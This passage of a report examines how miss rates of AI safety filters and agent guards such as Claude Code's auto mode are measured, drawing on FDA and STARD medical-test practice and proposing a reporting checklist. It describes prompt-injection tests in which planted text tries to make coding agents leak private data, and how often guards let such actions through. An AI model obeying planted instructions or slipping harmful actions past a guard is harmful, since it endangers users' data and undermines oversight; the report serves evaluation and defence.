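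These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. The model would then have found serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The ranking reverses once the pipeline flags auto sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if auto sessions run longer and contain more that the pipeline might flag. Both figures omit harmful sessions that the pipeline did not flag, as is usual with partial verification.

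Developers also chose which mode to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Neither percentage is a miss rate, because the grading does not count the dangerous actions that the classifier blocked.

### Zero successes in 720 attacks

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, text that the agent encountered was meant to make it do something harmful, such as leaking private data. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode.

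An attack of this kind succeeds only if the agent obeys the planted text and the guard then allows the resulting action. If the agent ignores the text, the guard has nothing harmful to judge. Without auto mode, the same models almost always ignored it, and the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. At that rate, there would be about an even chance of no successes in 720 attempts even if the guard allowed everything. A miss rate is the share of the agent's harmful actions that the guard allows, and the agent apparently proposed close to none.

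The test is more informative about the guard in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on its model succeeded 137 times in 720 with full access and 42 times with automatic review. If roughly the same attacks would have worked in both runs, the review let through about 31% of them. Most of the gap between the two companies' products in this test therefore comes from how often the agents followed the planted text. Repetitions of a scenario are also likely to have similar outcomes, so the result of zero successes is closer to 72 independent results than to 720. With 72, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4% instead of 0.4%.

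In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a guard on actions that the agent would not have chosen. They took 97 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark, listed possible actions for each, and instructed the agent to propose them one at a time. They put this instruction in the system prompt because auto mode allowed every action when it was in the user's message. Some of the actions belonged to attacks from the same benchmark, and auto mode would have allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 attacks (13%).

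The same run produced much higher miss rates under a different standard. Sharma and colleagues labelled an action "deny" whenever the task did not need it, even if it was harmless, such as checking an account balance while updating a rent payment. Auto mode allowed 54% of the actions with this label, or 30% when the researchers gave more weight to the more harmful ones. Anthropic designed auto mode to block dangerous actions, not harmless ones that the task doesn't need, so the 54% figure is a poor measure of its recall.

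### Benchmarks that combine several policies

Two filters can be hard to compare even on the same benchmark if it mixes definitions of harm. Harsh and colleagues used a benchmark that combines four datasets. Two contain only requests written to be harmful, the third has human labels, and the fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, has labels based on an automatic toxicity score. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items, so the filters' ranking depends largely on that score.

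Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, flagged 92% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22% of the harmful items in RealToxicityPrompts. EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier, did the opposite, flagging 7% on HarmBench and 71% on RealToxicityPrompts. Llama Guard also flagged only 12% of the items in the profanity category. A filter meant to stop dangerous requests may be right to let swearing through, but the benchmark counts each of these items as a miss.

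If each of the four datasets had equal weight, Llama Guard's recall would rise from 33% to 68%. Qwen Guard, which has the highest pooled recall at 84%, would drop to 82% and sixth place. Neither weighting is correct in general. A company comparing filters for its own use should weight the datasets by how closely they match its policy and traffic, and leave out those that enforce a different policy.

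The format of a benchmark's items can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a test of their own filter. About two thirds of the test's items placed text inside a fixed template that imitates a tool call. Putting the same harmful text into the template raised the filter's recall from 86% to 98%, so a test with a larger share of templated items would have given a lower miss rate for the same attacks.

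### Counting a flag as a block

Some filters can allow an item, block it, or refer it to a person for review. In one configuration, the filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited received 3,479 malicious items, blocked 28 and referred 3,269. Its recall is 94.8% if referrals count as catches and 0.8% if only blocks do.

The right choice depends on how often reviewers stop the malicious items referred to them. This configuration referred 68% of all items, including harmless ones, and people who face that many requests may approve most of them. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of malicious referrals, the whole system would stop about 14% of the attacks.

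Auto mode's miss rate also depends on which of its two stages is measured. The first stage failed to flag 6.6% of the 52 real incidents. The second stage cleared some of the incidents the first had flagged, which raised the miss rate to 17% but cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. Only the second stage's decision stops a command, so 17% is the figure that matters to a user. Comparing it with another guard's rate of unflagged items would be unfair to auto mode, because the 17% includes incidents that were flagged and then cleared.

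### What a fair head-to-head needs

Both guards should judge the same actions, with the same preceding messages. An evaluator can do this by recording the proposed actions once and replaying them to each guard. Running the agent twice on the same requests doesn't work, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ji and colleagues ran their 128 requests with and without auto mode, and the agent completed 42 safely with it and 38 without it. This is a fair comparison of outcomes, but it can't show how two guards would judge the same action, because each run produced its own actions.

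Both filters must also be scored against the same labels, under a policy that both are meant to enforce, and items that one filter fails to answer should still be counted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares filters on 160 inputs and keeps every failed output in the denominator. One filter gave invalid answers to 67 of the 160, and excluding those would have scored it on a different, possibly easier, set of items than the other filters.

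With shared items, the evaluator can report paired results: how many harmful actions both guards caught, how many neither caught, and how many only one of them caught. The last two counts, b for the first guard alone and c for the second alone, contain all the evidence of a difference. McNemar's test combines them:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the guards were equally good. Apollo's attacks can illustrate this, with an invented total of 1,000 and a starting miss rate of 12%. The new version would catch 60 attacks that the old one missed and miss 18 that the old one caught, so χ² is 41² / 78, or about 22. The miss rate falls by 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. If Apollo had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 attacks, the standard error would have been 1.3, and each set would have needed about 2.3 times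 as many attacks to match the paired comparison's precision.

Pairing also shows when two guards complement each other, which separate recall figures would not. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, the full filter caught 1,223 malicious items that a simpler set of rules missed, but the rules caught 50 that the full filter missed.

McNemar's test assumes that items are independent, but they often aren't. The 160 inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* are 40 scenarios with four versions of the user's permission, so an evaluator should treat the four versions as a group when calculating uncertainty. Guards built on language models also vary from run to run. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their auto mode test with identical inputs, 4% to 5% of the verdicts changed. At that rate, 40 to 50 verdicts would change among 1,000 actions, so an evaluator needs several runs of each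 guard before giving much weight to a small difference. The evaluator should also run both guards on the same harmless actions, because a guard can always lower its miss rate by blocking more.

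## What to report with a miss rate

The miss rates reported for Claude Code's auto mode differ, and readers can work out why only because Anthropic and the outside testers published details such as which actions they counted and who judged them harmful. Developers of safety filters have no agreed list of details to report. Medical researchers have had one since 2003, and the FDA has published advice on re-checking disagreements.

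### FDA's advice on discrepant results

FDA convened four expert panels on the subject in February 1998, two years after Hadgu's article, and issued its final, nonbinding guidance in 2007. In it, FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of a faulty comparison method. It advises manufacturers not to publish sensitivity, specificity or even a two-by-two table based on the resolved results.

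The FDA's example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition, shows why. The manufacturer scores the new test against an imperfect older test, but the example also gives each patient's true status.

| Cell | Patients | Truly have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed positives | 40 | 39 |
| Apparent false positives | 5 | 5 |
| Apparent misses | 4 | 1 |
| Agreed negatives | 171 | 6 |

The new test detects 40 of the 44 patients who test positive on the older test, or 90.9%. A perfect re-check of the nine disagreements would raise this to 45 of 46, or 97.8%. The true sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86.3%. The re-check corrects eight wrong results but moves the estimate further from the truth, because it leaves out the six patients both tests missed.

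FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by re-checking only the patients on whom the two tests disagreed, even if the re-check is perfect. The manufacturer must also re-check at least some of the patients on whom they agreed. If it has re-checked only the disagreements, it can still report the results in a separate table beside the original. In the example, that table would show that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, but it wouldn't show how accurate either test is.

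The guidance also warns against relying on overall agreement. In another example, two new tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients, but one detects 67.8% of the patients who tested positive on the older test and the other detects 97.6%. Two filters can likewise have the same overall accuracy but very different recall.

### Checklists for authors and reviewers

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. Researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and state whether the people who applied it knew the new test's results. They should explain how they handled unclear results, show how many participants reached each stage, and include a table comparing the test's results with those of the reference standard.

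None of the 30 items mentions changing reference results after comparing them with the test results. A study could therefore follow the whole list and still report an inflated sensitivity, although a careful reader would have enough information to notice.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted the list for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adding or modifying 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should also report who annotated the data and what experience they had, whether the cases resemble those expected in use, any commercial interests, and whether the system's outputs are available for audit.

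Such lists change practice slowly. After the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items than before. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Journal editors can require medical authors to follow a checklist, but many developers of safety filters publish on their own websites, without an editor who could do so.

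QUADAS is a tool for judging finished studies. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using the third version, published in February 2026, define the ideal study for their question, then rate the risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the new test, the target condition and the analysis. *Quadas-3* (2026) explains that they now rate each estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. This would suit safety filters, because one paper can contain both a sound raw miss rate and a doubtful adjudicated one, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does.

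An early use of the tool found problems like those in filter evaluations. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* reviews a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancers. The reviewers judged 16 of 28 accuracy estimates to be at high risk of bias in how the studies established the target condition. The studies' recurring faults included verifying only selected samples and leaving out equivocal results.

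### A list for safety filters

Ten items cover the ways in which labels and re-checks can distort a filter's miss rate.

| What to report | Reason | Closest medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and version | A small change of wording can turn misses into correct passes | STARD: describe the reference standard so that others can repeat it |
| Source of the test items | Selection determines which harms the filter could miss | STARD-AI: give the source of the data |
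| Share of each cell re-checked | A review of disagreements alone cannot lower recall | FDA: re-check some agreed cases |
| Who labelled, and what they could see | People tend to move towards a verdict they have seen | STARD: state whether assessors knew the test result |
| Labels changed in each direction | Changes that nearly all go one way suggest a change of policy | FDA: print the re-check results separately |
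| Raw and adjudicated tables | Without counts, nobody can check the correction | STARD: print the cross-tabulation |
| Undecidable items | Dropping them makes the test easier | STARD: explain how unclear results were handled |
| Cut-off and settings | One filter can have many miss rates | STARD: define the cut-off and say if it was set in advance |
| 95% intervals | Test sets often contain few harmful items | FDA: give intervals, and fractions as well as percentages |
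| Links between filter and reference | Shared errors count as correct results | FDA: create the reference independently of the test's results |

FDA advises against publishing a revised table because such tables assume that the agreed cases are correct. A developer that has sampled all four cells and weighted the results doesn't make that assumption, so it can publish an adjudicated table without going against this advice. A developer that re-checked only the disagreements should print the raw table and list the changed labels beside it, without recalculating the miss rate.

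Settings can greatly affect results even when the filter has no numerical cut-off. In *Safety-Flag*, a content moderation benchmark, Hu asked language models to choose option A to flag an item or option B to let it through. When Hu swapped the letters, one small model's miss rate on a set of immoral actions fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The model's name and the dataset alone would not explain either result.

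A complete statement can be short. The following example has 131 words and uses the invented test set of 1,000 messages:

> Acme tested Filter 2.1, with a cut-off of 0.5 set beforehand, on 1,000 random customer messages from June 2026. Two people who didn't know the filter's verdicts labelled the messages under the published Harm Policy 3.0. By their labels, the filter caught 80 harmful messages, missed 20, raised 45 false alarms and correctly passed 855, a miss rate of 20% (95% interval 13–29%). Two new reviewers, who saw neither verdicts nor labels, re-read all 65 disagreements, 40 of the catches and 285 of the correct passes. They changed 10 misses to harmless, changed 9 false alarms and 4 correct passes to harmful, and left two misses undecided. They changed no catches. After weighting for sampling, the counts were 89 caught, 22 missed, 36 false alarms and 853 correct passes. The miss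 rate was still 20% (95% interval 12–32%), or 18% if both undecided messages are harmless. Acme also trained the filter on this policy, so both sets of counts omit any harm that the policy omits.

If Acme had re-read only the 65 disagreements, it would have reported a miss rate of 10%. The four harmful messages reviewers found among the 285 passes represent 12 hidden misses, which cancel the improvement.

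### Three publications scored against the list

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, two openly available models that classify text under any policy the user supplies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares filters from several companies on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Hu's benchmark tests ten open models, four of them dedicated safety filters, on about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Half of the items are harmful.

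None of the three changed any labels, so none raised a filter's recall through adjudication. The items on re-checking and changed labels therefore don't count against them, which leaves eight items.

| Item | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No | Partly: prints the filters' prompts but not the datasets' labelling rules | Yes: shows how each dataset's categories become "flag" or "do not flag" |
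| Source of items | Partly: names two public sets but does not describe the internal one | Yes | Yes: releases the item IDs |
| Who labelled, and what they saw | No | Partly: mentions human labels for one set | Partly: describes the label audit better than the original labelling |
| Tables | No: gives only F1 and exact-match accuracy | Partly: gives recall and specificity | Yes: releases every verdict |
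| Undecidable items | No | Partly: says that it dropped items without usable labels | Partly: drops the middle scores in one dataset without giving a count |
| Cut-off and settings | No | Partly: omits the rule for one filter's middle verdict | Yes: also tests other wordings |
| Intervals | No: mentions significance once | No | Partly: prints them for other measures but not for miss rates |
| Links | Partly: says that some policies and data are its own | Partly: discloses its partnership with NVIDIA | Yes: identifies filters trained on related data |

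OpenAI's report scores lowest, but it is mostly about how the models behave as chatbots, and only about a page covers classification. There, OpenAI reports that its internal classifier did better on two of the three tests, and warns that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can also do better.

These figures are not enough to calculate a miss rate. The larger model's F1 on OpenAI's public moderation dataset is 82.9%, which is compatible with any recall from 71% (if every flag is correct) to 100%. On the internal test it scored 46.3%, but an item counted as correct only if the model matched the reference labels for every policy supplied. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would score 48%. OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied, or which of the model's three levels of reasoning effort it used for these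 tests.

Artificial Analysis is much more open about its method. It publishes the policy or prompt it gave each filter and reports false alarms alongside misses. One of its datasets, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so a reader can reconstruct the table of counts from the recall and specificity, then calculate the confidence intervals that Artificial Analysis leaves out. For example, a recall of 90% on 200 prompts has a 95% interval from 85% to 93%.

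A larger gap concerns Qwen Guard's middle verdict, "controversial". Artificial Analysis says it converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", but doesn't say which one it used for "controversial". In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, that choice moved the filter's recall between 47% and 84%. Hu also points out that WildGuard's training data overlaps with WildGuardTest, but Artificial Analysis tested WildGuard on that benchmark without mentioning the overlap.

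Hu comes closest to reporting everything on the list, mainly because anyone can recalculate the results from the released verdicts. Recalculating is useful for the five of six general-purpose models that missed none of the 100 harmful prompts from XSTest. Hu's bootstrapping method would give their miss rates an interval of 0% to 0%, but the upper 95% bound is about 3%.

Hu also audited 150 labels, 25 from each of six datasets, chosen without using any filter's verdict. Two language models acted as judges and relabelled the items without seeing the original labels. Overall, they agreed well with the original labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). But on one dataset, Aegis, the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the judges agreed with each other at 0.91. With 25 items, these figures imply that both judges rejected the same four labels. Either those labels were wrong or the Aegis labellers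 had applied a different policy from the judges. Hu does not report whether the judges moved labels towards harmful or harmless, so a reader can't tell whether the miss rates on Aegis might be too high or too low.

### Reasons for publishing less

A small developer can report all ten items even if it can't afford a second labelling panel, because only the re-check adds much cost. The developer already knows its policy, its settings and where its test items came from, and it needs the table of counts to calculate a miss rate. FDA says that re-testing disagreements is not statistically necessary, so the cheapest sound option is to re-check nothing, publish the raw figures and report that 0% of each cell was re-checked.

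If the developer of the invented filter could afford only 100 more readings, it could use them on a random sample of the 855 agreed negatives. If none were harmful, there would probably be at most 25 hidden misses, and the miss rate would be at most 36% instead of the measured 20%. This limit is loose, but re-reading the 65 disagreements would not have given any limit.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold information, because a test of whether a filter blocks instructions for making nerve agents may contain text that nobody should publish. The list does not include that text. Hu releases item IDs, labels and verdicts, and readers must get the content from the original datasets, two of which restrict access. For a private test set, the developer could let an outside auditor inspect the items and stored outputs.

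The full policy text is the item developers are most likely to withhold, since a detailed policy might name the chemicals or techniques that the filter is meant to block. They can leave out those passages but should publish the rest, with a version number so that readers can see when the policy changes. Hu also acknowledges that published results could help an attacker find a filter that is weak on a particular harm. Developers should therefore be careful with miss rates for narrow categories, but they should still publish the overall counts.

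Another risk is that developers may train their next filter on published labels and score well without catching more harm in use. The list asks only for counts, not individual labels, so this risk is no reason to drop anything from it either. A developer that wants to release labels, as Hu did, can keep a second set private for later tests. The list's item on links matters more once labels are public. In Hu's results, WildGuard had the lowest average miss rate of the four dedicated filters, 10.9% over six datasets, but its training data overlapped with one of them. Because the overlap was disclosed, readers can work out how much it could matter. Even if WildGuard missed nothing on that dataset, its average over the other five would be 13.1%, so including the dataset lowered the average by at most about two points.

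Companies also have good reasons to define harm differently. ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Many of these misses are correct under that policy. Rankings that ignore policy are therefore unreliable, which makes it more important to report the policy with the miss rate. A developer that overturns a benchmark's labels because its own policy is narrower should also say that it is measuring something different from the original benchmark.

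### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to publish error rates. According to the European Commission, online services that carry or store other people's content have had to publish yearly moderation reports since February 2024. Article 15 of the act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. This applies to a social network that uses moderation software, but not to a company that only releases a safety filter for others to download.

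The article gives no method for finding misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the law specifies neither the ground truth nor the dataset for measuring accuracy. The paper also warns against taking "accuracy" literally when harmful content is rare. If 0.05% of messages were harmful, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.95% accurate but miss every harmful message.

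The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* later standardised the reports. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. Agarwal and colleagues quote the template's request for recall "for automatically removed content". A platform that took this wording literally would report precision. YouTube's two reported recalls, one near 0% and the other near 100%, suggest that the template has not produced a common method.

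A platform cannot fill this gap from its own activity logs. Davy argues that counts of an automated system's actions can never reveal its mistakes, because somebody has to judge whether each decision was right. Article 37 of the DSA requires independent audits of the largest platforms, and Zornetta (2026) regards these audits as one of the act's most significant remedies for disclosures that outsiders cannot verify. An auditor could have people label a random sample of the posts the software left up, as Singh and colleagues did for Bluesky. But unless the platform and the auditor agree on a policy and labelling method, they could calculate very different miss rates from the same posts.
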